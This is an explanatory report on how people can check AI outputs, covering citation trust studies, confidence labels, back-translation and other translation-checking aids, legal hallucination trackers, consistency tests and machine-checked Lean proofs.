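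Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that citations raised people's trust in a chatbot's answers, even when the citations were random, but relevant citations raised it more. The 303 participants each asked the chatbot ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted the answers. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, shown as numbers that revealed a web address when the participant pointed at them. For some participants, the researchers replaced the links with random ones from other people's questions. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

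These results may differ because the bad links were of different kinds. A link taken from someone else's question can look out of place, while an invented reference, the kind language models produce, usually fits the topic. If that is the reason, people can reject irrelevant sources at a glance but not false ones.

Ding's participants seldom looked at the citations. Of the 197 people who saw any, 83 pointed at one at least once, but they did so in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. When they looked at random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations, so random citations seem to have raised trust only when nobody looked at them.

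### Confidence labels and source icons

Some designers propose labels that tell users how much to trust each answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied such labels in *When Should I Trust This?*, using interviews, a survey and an experiment. All participants were in the United States and already used AI. The researchers worked at the University of Copenhagen and Meta.

All eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had double-checked its answer. Several switched between meanings within one interview. A label of "85% confident" could therefore mislead people even if it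 were perfectly calibrated. Someone who reads it as "85% of this is true" may trust the one sentence they need, and someone who reads it as "already checked" may not check the answer at all.

In one survey, 1,000 people reported how they verify what chatbots tell them. Of these, 94.7% verified some of the time, 3.9% never did and 1.4% always did. Their most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave and seeing what other people had written. The least common were asking the chatbot for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 38% of participants reported always verifying. This gap suggests that the figures depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

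Respondents were also fairly sure of their own judgement. Only 4.6% had no confidence in their ability to evaluate a chatbot's accuracy, although 81% had noticed at least one false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days. The 81% excludes people who received wrong answers but didn't notice. When asked why they double-checked, 58.5% said they wanted to be sure for themselves, 52.2% wanted to be sure before passing the information on, and 38.9% said the stakes were high.

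In the experiment, each of 5,151 people saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer. The answer was about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the designs were ones a user could easily see in a real app: a plain answer, a label reading high or low confidence, or icons for the sources. The others showed the confidence level as a percentage or in a speech bubble, or combined source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree." The researchers varied the confidence level independently of whether the answer was right, so high-confidence answers were no more likely to be correct.

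People barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, giving them average accuracy ratings of 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5. Answers labelled high-confidence also rated 0.15 points above those labelled low-confidence, so an uninformative label affected ratings about as much as correctness did. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. People trusted the drug answers less than the others, including the answer with the correct dose.

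The type of indicator explained only about 0.3% of the variation in trust, and ratings often did not differ from those for a plain answer. Interviewees had mostly preferred percentages because they seemed exact, but percentages produced the lowest trust in the experiment. Li and Aral found that colouring parts of an answer according to the model's confidence lowered trust even where confidence was high. Drawing attention to confidence may remind people that the answer could be wrong.

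The participants then learned whether the answer was right, and the effect of the indicators on trust disappeared. Correctness accounted for 0.2% of the variation in trust before this feedback and 49% after it. Trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong, with larger falls after high-confidence labels. Users who never learn whether an answer is right are left with their first impression, including whatever the label added to it.

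The experiment measured participants' opinions about a single screenshot. They did not have to act on the answer and could not open a source. The experiment shows that people cannot correct for an uninformative label, but not how much an accurate label would help.

### Looking harder or not looking

Zhang and colleagues tested an accurate signal by showing some participants a panel beside the text with the number of its claims that had support, such as "5/5 Claims Verified." The researchers set the panel by hand so that it was always right. With the panel, true summaries averaged 8.08 and false ones 3.93, a much larger gap than the 6.70 and 5.04 with a "Made with AI" banner. All the false summaries with the panel were about matcha, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

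A working version of the panel would have to find the supporting evidence itself. When Zhang and colleagues searched the web for evidence on 200 AI answers, a right answer had more support than a wrong one only 47% of the time, slightly below chance. Many web pages support popular misconceptions. A panel based on this measure would look the same as the accurate one, and people who had learned to depend on it would have no reason to read more closely.

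A cue can prompt people to check an answer more carefully, or they can rely on the cue instead of checking. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review experiments on this problem in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and separate three steps: suspecting that an answer needs checking, checking it and relying on it. They argue that sources make checking easier, while explanations can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

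The Theta experiment supports this only in part. Adding sources to an answer without an explanation increased the time people spent from 53 to 83 seconds when the answer was wrong, and from 63 to 74 seconds when it was right. That suggests some people found a conflict and tried to resolve it. Adding an explanation instead cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65% to 28%, but adding sources also cut it, to 47%. The same three links therefore seem to have led some people to investigate and satisfied others. Warren's interviewees differed in a similar way. One would use a confidence rating to decide "how much research I should put in myself", while the one who took high confidence to mean that the system had double-checked saw no need to do any.

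Most experiments record whether people relied on an answer but not whether they suspected or checked it, so they cannot separate these responses. People may rely less on wrong answers because they check carefully or because they distrust every answer. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings that AI makes mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. In one study, they helped people catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately across three kinds of task.

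Specific cues probably work better because they give people something to check, but the user has to be able to check it. Anyone can compare the population of Brazil with that of South America, but a link to a Spanish article is of little use to someone who reads only English, unless they translate the article and trust the translation.

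## Checking a translation you cannot read

When two people communicate through machine translation, often neither can check it alone. If a doctor uses it to translate English discharge instructions for a patient who reads Chinese, the doctor cannot read the translation and the patient does not know what the doctor wrote. Most aids for checking translations are designed for the writer, and either turn the translation into something the writer can read or provide a model's judgement of it.

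### Back-translation

Back-translation means translating the translation back into the source language. Many apps do this with one click by swapping the two languages. The writer then compares two texts in a familiar language, looking for differences in meaning. Either translation step can introduce these differences, and the writer sees only the combined result.

In the instruction "Hold the kidney medicine until you speak with your kidney doctor", "hold" means "stop taking". The first row of the table uses a real Google Translate error that Deng and colleagues cite, and the other two rows are invented.

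| | What the Chinese tells the patient | What comes back in English | What the writer concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error exposed** | Keep taking the medicine until you speak with the doctor | "Keep taking the kidney medicine until you speak with your kidney doctor" | The translation is wrong, which is true |
| **Error hidden** | Keep the medicine in your hand until you speak with the doctor | "Hold the kidney medicine until you speak with your kidney doctor" | The translation is right, which is false |
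| **False alarm** | Stop taking the medicine until you speak with the doctor | "Save the kidney medicine until you speak with your kidney doctor" | The translation may be wrong, which is false |

Translating back into English hides the first error because the English word "hold" covers both meanings, so the original sentence reappears. A translation system can also correct an error by producing what the writer probably meant. The false alarm comes from a mistake in the translation back into English, which the patient would never see.

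Suppose the return trip hides a share *h* of the errors, and the writer overlooks a share *o* of those that remain visible. The miss rate is then

$$m = h + (1-h)\,o$$

If back-translation hides 5% of errors and the writer overlooks a third of the rest, the check misses about 37% of all errors. The false alarm rate depends on how often back-translation distorts a correct translation and how readily the writer rejects a translation over a small difference.

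Some problems do not show up even in an accurate back-translation. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* lists awkward phrasing, the wrong level of formality, mismatched register and lost cultural nuance. Spanish, for example, has a familiar and a polite word for "you". If the translation addresses an elderly patient with the familiar one, it still comes back as "you", and the doctor cannot tell that it might sound rude. Ambiguity can also disappear, as with the two meanings of "hold". A back-translation also cannot reveal a mistake in the original, because a wrong dose translated correctly in both directions still matches the source.

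### How often the return trip hides an error

Translation researchers have long warned against back-translation, which means checking a translation by translating it back into the original language. In an example from 2005, a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" came back as perfect English. Some early systems also copied words they could not translate, so those words came back unchanged.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* reports that current language models are largely free of these problems. Models told to translate faithfully tended to reproduce awkward phrasing instead of smoothing it over. The researchers also tested 60 sentences full of idioms, ambiguous words and shifts of register, and models ranked in nearly the same order on these as on ordinary text. Round-trip scores for six model variants had a correlation of 0.94 with users' ratings.

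This is good evidence that round trips can rank models. It is less help to a writer checking one sentence, because a method can rank models correctly and still miss many individual errors. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, cites earlier research in which round-trip scores matched human ratings well for whole systems but poorly for single sentences. *M-GATE*, which also uses round trips, acknowledges that the result combines the quality of both translation directions. In a language the model handles badly, the writer should therefore expect more false alarms from the translation back, as well as more real errors.

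Oksanen measured hidden errors directly, using farm machinery manuals in 24 languages besides English. The test set contained 5,332 translated passages, each with one planted error, such as a changed number, a missing "not" or a "must" weakened to "should". A small open language model translated the passages back into English, and a program checked whether the error was still visible. Oksanen then trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer and repeated the test.

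Excluding deleted conditions, which the program could not judge reliably, 87% of the errors were clearly visible in the back-translation before training and 67% after. For weakened obligations, the share fell from 94% to 30%. In one case, the Estonian text said used oil "should" be collected, and the trained model translated this back as "must". Oksanen checked a small sample by eye and saw the weakened obligation in all nine back-translations from the untrained model and none of the nine from the trained one.

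Some of the errors lost in back-translation came out as garbled sentences, which a careful reader might question. If those count as visible, the share of completely hidden errors rose from 5% to 23%.

The training had taught the model what such manuals usually contain. English instructions often use "must" where other languages use a plain imperative, so the model learned to add it. Both versions had been prompted to translate exactly and not to correct anything. The model's score on a standard measure of translation quality rose from 80.0 to 84.9, so a buyer comparing scores would have picked the version that hid more errors. A hospital could have the same problem if it trained a translation model on its own leaflets and then used it to check new ones.

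The test used planted errors and a small model, so the percentages may not apply to the large models that most people use. Still, few errors disappeared completely when the untrained model translated the text back, which suggests that a general-purpose translator is safer for this step than one specialised in the text being checked.

### Question-and-answer tables

Comparing two long sentences takes concentration, and a reader can easily pass over one changed word. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, broke the comparison into questions. One language model splits the source text into simple facts and another writes questions about them. The second model then answers each question twice, once from the source and once from a back-translation. For the mistranslated kidney instruction, the writer might see this:

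| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| What should you do with the kidney medicine? | Hold it | Keep taking it |
| Until when? | Until you speak with your kidney doctor | Until you talk to your kidney doctor |

The first row puts the error in plain view. The second shows how a harmless rewording can look like a mismatch.

The table misses every error that the back-translation hides. *AskQE* assumes that a high-quality translation system is unlikely to hide errors and will, at worst, add new ones that make the user too cautious. Oksanen's result weakens that assumption, since training raised the return translator's quality score but also made it hide more errors. The method can also miss errors that no question covers. In tests with planted errors, it reliably gave low scores to altered or missing information, but it had trouble with changes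 of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small", and with added details that the context already implied.

The researchers also used the tables to calculate an automatic score, which they tested on biomedical translations in which professional translators had marked the errors. Decisions to accept or reject a translation based on the best version of this score matched the translators' verdict 76% of the time, compared with 69% for a score that compared the source with the whole back-translation. But a rule that rejected a translation only after five mismatched answers reached 74%. Texts had only 3.4 questions on average, so that rule must have accepted most translations, and the best score may have been little better than accepting everything. A person reading the table could do better than the score, because a person can tell whether a mismatched answer is only worded differently or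 means the opposite.

### Highlighted errors

Other aids work without back-translation. A model compares the source with the translation and estimates where, or how badly, the translation fails. Researchers call this quality estimation when the model has no human translation to compare with.

Error highlights mark words that may be wrong, often in different colours for minor, major and critical errors. For the kidney instruction, the doctor might see the Chinese characters for "keep taking" in red. The colour shows where an error may be but not what it is, and the doctor cannot read the characters to find out. If the translation leaves words out, there may be nothing to highlight.

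Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, instead highlighted words in the writer's own text that seemed to have caused a bad translation. The writer can read these highlights, but the model was poor at identifying bad words, scoring between 0.14 and 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Quality scores and written assessments

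A quality score rates a translation with a single number. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) converted such scores into three labels for doctors, because people struggle to interpret raw scores. Each label described a Chinese translation as consistent with the English, keeping most of its meaning, or keeping only some of it.

A single wrong word can make an instruction dangerous while leaving most of its meaning intact. Bilingual physicians judged that nine of the 28 translations in the study posed at least a moderate clinical risk. The model labelled two of those nine as consistent and five as keeping most of the meaning, and gave the other two the lowest label.

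A written assessment can describe a specific problem, such as the Chinese having "keep taking" where the English has "hold". This is more useful to the writer than a score if it is correct. But the writer cannot check the assessment against the translation, and the assessment does not show errors the model missed.

Oksanen also trained the same small model to compare each English passage with its translation and either report a difference or answer "Same meaning." Before training, it flagged 19% of the planted errors and 19% of the unmodified passages, so its verdicts carried almost no information. After training, it flagged 91% of the errors and 3% of the unmodified passages.

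The second result did not carry over to real translations. When Oksanen examined 20 of the trained model's alerts on unmodified Finnish text, 19 were false. About half of the false alerts came from a normal Finnish way of saying "must", which the model treated as "should". The model also did poorly on kinds of errors that had not appeared in its training. It caught between 4% and 55% of numbers that had become ten times smaller, depending on the training run, and it never flagged a torque unit that had changed from "Nm" to "N".

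A simple program that compared the numbers and units in the two texts caught every planted change to them. It also flagged 38% of harmless edits, such as a different thousands separator. Writers can make the same comparison by eye when both languages use the same digits. In a dosage instruction, this can catch some of the most dangerous errors without any knowledge of the other language.

### What English speakers did with the four aids

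A second study, *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), tested these aids on people. The researchers recruited 73 US residents who spoke English as a first language and knew little or no Spanish, and excluded one who failed the attention checks. Participants imagined sharing official COVID-19 guidance with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 sentences, they saw the English and a Spanish translation and decided whether the translation was safe to share or needed review by a bilingual person. They then decided again with one of four aids, assigned at random.

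Bilingual annotators had judged half of the translations safe and half in need of review. The last three columns of the table below are calculated from the accuracy Ki and colleagues report separately for good and bad translations. The final column assumes that one translation in ten is bad.

| Aid | Final accuracy | Bad translations accepted | Good translations held back | Accepted translations that would be bad |
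|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first decision) | 62% | 49% | 27% | 6.9% |
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 45% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Written explanation | 69.3% | 32% | 29% | 4.8% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 38% | 20% | 5.0% |
| Question-and-answer table | 76.5% | 31% | 15% | 3.9% |

All the aids except highlights significantly improved accuracy. The highlights appeared on the Spanish text, and participants who used them reported the most mental effort. Participants who used question-and-answer tables had the highest final accuracy, significantly above those who used explanations or highlights. Their lead over the back-translation group was not significant, and they had been more accurate than that group before seeing any aid (65.9% against 60.3%). Both groups improved by about 11 percentage points, so the study does not show that the tables work better than the back-translation they are built on.

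Bad translations were harder to recognise than good ones. Even with the tables, participants accepted nearly a third of the bad ones. They also often kept their first decisions. Participants who had initially accepted a bad translation changed their minds 31% of the time with highlights, 42% with back-translation, 47% with tables and 53% with explanations.

Explanations therefore did the most to make people reconsider a bad translation, but they also made people reject good ones. Ki and colleagues count it as over-reliance on the aid, rather than on the translation, when someone drops a correct decision after seeing the aid. This happened in 13.3% of decisions with explanations, 10.0% with highlights, 7.8% with tables and 7.2% with back-translation. In 31 of the 48 cases with explanations, the person rejected a good translation. Explanations were about as effective as tables at stopping bad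 translations, but they led people to hold back almost twice as many good ones.

The miss-rate formula gives a rough idea of where back-translation failed. If translating the text back hid 5% of the errors, as it did with Oksanen's untrained model, a 38% miss rate means participants overlooked about a third of the errors they could have seen. This is only an illustration, because the two studies used different texts and systems, but it suggests that a better return translator would solve only part of the problem.

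Several features of the study limit how far its figures apply. Each group had only about 18 people. Spanish shares many words with English, which may be why participants did better than chance without any aid. A language such as Chinese offers far fewer clues. The researchers also took their sentences from a dataset of human translations into which GPT-4o had inserted errors. Because the rest of each sentence was intact, the error probably stood out more in the back-translation than it would among the small distortions of an ordinary machine translation.

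Bad translations are also much rarer in practice. In the 2019 test of Google Translate on discharge instructions, 2% of Spanish sentences contained an error that could cause clinically significant harm. At that rate, 1,000 sentences would include 20 with such an error. People who judged them as accurately as the back-translation group would catch about 12 of the 20 but also reject about 190 good sentences. After rejecting so many good translations, they would probably become less strict, and might accept nearly everything, including some of the 12 bad sentences they would otherwise have caught.

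### Why earlier studies reached different conclusions

Mehandru and colleagues tested back-translation and quality labels on 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians read sentences from real emergency-department instructions, with translations by Google Translate, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. They first did this without an aid, and then 35 of them saw back-translations and 30 saw quality labels.

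The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy, which adds points for right decisions and subtracts points for wrong ones, counting confident decisions more. It rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation.

But physicians with back-translations were much better at stopping dangerous errors. When an instruction about two antibiotics was badly translated, 94% of them decided not to hand it over, compared with 53% of those with quality labels. For a sentence telling the patient that surgeons had drained their knee, the figures were 91% and 37%. Back-translation did not always help, however. Only 31% of physicians who had it rejected a Chinese mistranslation of a warning to avoid ibuprofen and aspirin.

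The quality-label group did better overall because it accepted more of the adequate translations. The better aid therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Holding back a good translation may mean waiting for an interpreter, while handing over a bad one may lead a patient to take the wrong medicine. Afterwards, physicians expressed more confidence in the quality labels than in Google Translate's back-translations (2.6 against 1.6 out of 5), although the group using the labels had let more dangerous errors through.

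Zouhar and colleagues asked 52 English-speaking participants to write requests for web forms, such as a hotel booking, in Czech or Estonian. Participants could reword the English until they were satisfied with the translation, and then rated their confidence in it. Back-translation raised confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly improve the translations, as judged by native speakers.

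These participants could improve a translation only by rewording the English. Sometimes this worked. In one translation, the writer was teaching a son "Englishman", and changing "English" to "English language" fixed it. But another participant replaced "my ID has expired" with "my ID is out of date", which changed the Czech from a correct phrase to one meaning that the ID had become obsolete. A back-translation could easily render that as "out of date" again and hide the error.

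The translations also left little room for improvement, averaging 4.19 out of 5. Because most of them were good, the extra confidence was sometimes justified. But confidence had a correlation of only 0.14 with quality, so it was a poor guide to whether a particular translation was right.

The three studies therefore conflict less than their main results suggest. Back-translation helped people spot bad translations when they could reject them, but did little for people who had to write better ones. Ki's participants also made fewer needless rejections with it than without an aid, while Mehandru's physicians gained nothing overall. The texts may explain this difference. Ki's good translations were written by humans, with at most a minor change, so they probably came back in clean English. Mehandru's came from a machine and contained medical shorthand such as "clonazepam bridge", which could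 easily come back as odd English even if the Chinese was adequate.

The results for quality estimation differ partly because the studies presented the estimates in different forms. Physicians could act on a label in plain English, but coloured marks on Spanish words gave Ki's participants very little to act on. All three studies also used translation systems older than today's best models, which probably make fewer errors on common language pairs. Fewer errors would not necessarily mean that people notice a larger share of those that remain.

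### When the reader knows only the target language

A back-translation would not help a patient who is told in Chinese to keep taking the kidney medicine, because it would be in English. The Chinese reads naturally, and the patient cannot tell from it that the doctor wrote the opposite.

Xiao and colleagues studied museum visitors who read English translations of Spanish messages. Visitors who saw misleading errors, and learned that they had chosen the wrong photo, were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English, but the comparison did not help those who did not know Spanish well.

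The other aids would need changes for such readers. Highlights might become more useful, since the reader can understand the marked words and ask the sender about them. Written assessments would need to be in the reader's language. Ki and colleagues suggest question tables based on a translation of the source, but these would depend on a second translation that the reader cannot check. Ki and colleagues did not test any of these versions.

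A stronger model may be able to pick out the passages most likely to be wrong. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had three language models translate 15,493 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali, an ancient Indian language that few people can translate. A panel of stronger models then compared each translation with the Pali and scored its risk of error. In a sample of 3,000 translations, the 10% with the highest risk scores contained 81.6% of the major errors. Translating the English back into Pali added little, as did comparing the three models' translations.

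Language models had also decided which translations in that sample contained major errors, so the figure may partly reflect models agreeing with one another. But the panel's scores were still the best signal when Metzger checked them against 500 translations judged by hand. A panel of models no stronger than the translators did clearly worse. A library with one Pali scholar can use such scores to choose which passages the scholar should check. A reader with no scholar to ask learns which passages to distrust but not how to correct them, and nearly a fifth of the major errors would be in passages that seemed safe.

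Another check is to ask the recipient to explain the message in their own words, a technique known as teach-back. The clinicians interviewed by Deng and colleagues often used it with treatment plans. A patient who answers "I will take the kidney medicine every day until my appointment" exposes the error. Unlike a back-translation, the answer shows what a person understood, so it can also reveal wording that was accurate but confusing. But the reply may have to go through the same translation app, and it has to be more specific than the nanny's "I can handle them" in Robertson and Díaz's role-play.

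## Sources, consistency tests and machine-checked proofs

Teach-back works because a doctor who cannot judge whether the Chinese is right can still judge whether the patient plans to stop taking the medicine. Users can check many AI outputs in a similarly indirect way by looking up a cited source, asking the same question twice, trying the tool on questions with known answers or running the code it wrote. An indirect check never tests quite the same thing as the original question, so a wrong output can still pass.

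### Tracing a source

If an AI answer cites a court case, anyone can check whether the case exists. Checking whether the case supports the claim takes more effort, and judging whether it helps the client takes legal knowledge. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches each kind of mistake with a check that can catch it.

| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
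| The case does not exist | A free lookup tool |
| The case exists but does not support the point | A careful reading of the case |
| A later court overturned the case or set it aside | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case |
| The argument hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, a US non-profit that runs one such lookup tool. The tool compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection. A match shows only that the case exists, and the tool could flag a real case if the collection lacks it.

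Many people skip even this check. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions involving such inventions. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, who know how to look up a case. In Britain, Lee's separate *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

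Lawyers caught citing fake cases sometimes do it again. In June 2026, Mike Masnick wrote on the website Techdirt that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, had cited fake cases and then filed a corrected brief containing more of them. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* covers a California attorney who included fictitious citations and holdings in three filings. The judge barred the attorney from the case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

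The number of new cases in Charlotin's database has been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and considers the total small. But the database can include only fabrications that someone noticed, and a real case cited for a point it does not support is harder to notice than an invented one.

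When a model invents fewer cases, users who already look up every case may benefit less than the lower error rate suggests. Suppose 1,000 AI-written citations include 60 invented cases and 40 real cases that do not support the point. Looking up every case to confirm that it exists removes the 60 and leaves 40 bad citations among 940, or 4.3%. If a better model invents only 10 cases but still misuses 40 real ones, the same check leaves 40 bad citations among 990, or 4.0%. The model's error rate has halved, from 10% to 5%, but these users are hardly any safer. The share of errors that the lookup misses has doubled, from 40% to 80%, because most of the better model's errors are misused real cases, which the lookup cannot detect.

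Invented references are also common in science, where authors and reviewers usually know the field. Yin (2026, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated 146,932 AI-invented ones for 2025 alone. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them.

Opening a cited source catches more errors than only looking it up. According to The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don't Check Out* (2026), an audit of 1,826 citations by the search tool Perplexity found that 34.7% led to pages that would not open or contained none of the cited figures. Readers could have caught these errors without knowing anything about the topic. Recognising an overclaim, such as a correlation reported as a cause, can require some knowledge of statistics even with the paper open.

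A source can also support a claim but be wrong itself. The second audit found a network of three websites with 215,128 machine-generated pages about the "best software", written for AI tools to cite. The network had become the third-largest source of evidence behind Perplexity's product recommendations. A user who opened one of these pages would have found exactly what Perplexity reported.

### Asking again

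Users can catch some errors without an outside source. They can reword a question, ask its opposite, or repeat it in a new session, where the model has no access to its earlier answer. If a chatbot answers "yes" to both "Is it safe to take these two medicines together?" and "Is it dangerous to take them together?", at least one answer is wrong. A user can spot this contradiction without knowing any pharmacology, but still won't know which answer to believe.

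Contradictions can give users a minimum for the error rate *e*, even if they cannot check any single answer. If someone asks each of 100 yes-or-no questions in two forms and gets 12 contradictions, at least 12 of the 200 answers are wrong, or 6%. The actual rate could be much higher, because both answers in a matching pair can be wrong.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), covers 22 of these questions, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact found only a handful of clear inconsistencies, although one model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether. Chatbots also presented outdated information as current, and gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Repeating a question would not expose these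 errors if the chatbot made them every time. Rewording it to ask about Scotland and England separately might expose the regional errors, if the answers gave different rules.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured consistency on 136 sets of four closely related questions that most people find easy. One question asked how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture had no steam rising from them. The researchers varied details within each set, such as names, layout or the order of clauses, so the right answer could change too. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each, the average fell to 86%.

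That is a smaller fall than independent mistakes would produce. If every attempt had a separate 3% chance of failing, a model would get through all 16 attempts only 61% of the time:

$$0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$$

The models did better than this because they tended to get the same questions wrong repeatedly. That makes asking again a less effective way for users to catch errors. The scores that Kelly and colleagues report imply that when one of the top five models got a question wrong, three more attempts would all be wrong about 69% of the time. Asking three more times would therefore produce at least one right answer in only about 31% of cases. The user might catch somewhat more errors than that, because a model can also contradict one wrong answer with another.

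These figures come only from questions that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. But repeated mistakes also occur on text questions. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) analyses data in which GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, answered each question 50 times. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, the most common of the 50 answers was wrong in 42% to 60% of cases across four settings. If the model had been equally likely to get every question right, the most common answer would have been wrong about 9% of the time in one setting and almost never in the other three.

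This happened because the model favoured a particular wrong answer on certain questions. That preference alone accounted for 81% to 93% of the agreement when the most common answer was wrong. Suppose a model picks one wrong option 70% of the time and the right option 30% of the time. Three fresh sessions will all give the wrong option in 34% of cases and the right one in 3%. In the other 63%, the user will see a contradiction. But if all three answers match, they are about 13 times as likely to be wrong as right.

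Across many questions, agreement is still some evidence of correctness. In the same study, a randomly chosen right answer had more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one between 61% and 85% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A user can reasonably trust a repeated answer more, but not as much as the same answer from three people who worked it out separately. Asking a different model may help, though different models can make the same mistakes.

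### Questions with known answers

A user can also estimate *e* by trying the tool on questions from the same field whose answers they can look up. For example, a tenant who reads only English might have a few old letters from a Spanish-speaking landlord, along with a professional's translations. The tenant can run the letters through an app and compare the results with the professional's English.

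A few right answers prove little. If a tool has an error rate of *e* and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets *n* test questions in a row right is

$$(1-e)^n$$

A tool that is wrong 10% of the time will answer ten questions correctly in a row 35% of the time, and 30 questions 4% of the time. So 30 correct answers in a row make an error rate of 10% unlikely. It would take about 300 to make an error rate of 1% equally unlikely.

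The test questions also have to resemble the ones the user cares about, and users find it hard to judge which ones do. Kelly and colleagues tested models on sets of four nearly identical questions. When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a set, it usually failed exactly one and got the other three right on every attempt. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. That question had 78 failures in 108 attempts, compared with 11 failures on the other three questions together. A user who saw only a right answer to one of those three would not have known that the model failed the fourth.

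Questions that seem difficult to a person can also be easy for a model. Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 types of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. People found counting objects easy, but it was one of the tasks on which models were least accurate. A user who tests a tool on the hardest questions they can find, and assumes it will answer the easy ones correctly, may therefore be testing the wrong questions.

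Questions with published answers are also a weaker test because the model may have learned the answers in training. Kelly and colleagues kept 432 of their 544 questions private to reduce this problem. In about 8% of the wrong answers they examined, the model had answered the familiar version of a question instead of the altered one it was given, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. Recent or private material, such as the tenant's letters, makes a fairer test than famous examples.

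### Running the code

Someone who cannot program can still run a program and see what it does, but this only shows whether it works in the cases they try.

Suppose an office manager asks an AI for a scheduling program, and the program treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. The manager could test every year from 1901 to 2099 without finding a fault. But the program would get 2100 wrong, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. To think of testing 2100, the manager would have to know this rule already. If the AI also wrote the tests, it might have made the same mistake in them.

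More tests help, but nobody can try every input. A program that takes any two dates within a century has more than 1.3 billion possible inputs. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lorica (2026) discusses an alternative with Leonardo de Moura, who created the programming language Lean. Someone writes an exact specification of what the program should do, and a computer checks a proof that the program meets it.

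A machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification covers every possible input. If the specification included the century rule, no valid proof could exist for the faulty leap-year program. But the same program would pass if the manager wrote "every fourth year is a leap year" as the specification. The manager doesn't have to think of every test, but does have to specify the correct behavior exactly.

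### A proof that no one has read

Mathematicians have taken this approach furthest. A formal proof spells out every step in a language like Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules of logic. Writing these proofs used to be extremely slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

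On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean and came with a four-page note and no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is too long for anyone to read, but nobody needs to read it. The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) gives four conditions that such a proof has to meet.

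| Condition | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement means the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people, who all produced the same proof file |
| The code proves that statement and not another | Two independent comparison programs |
| Every step of the proof is valid | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers |

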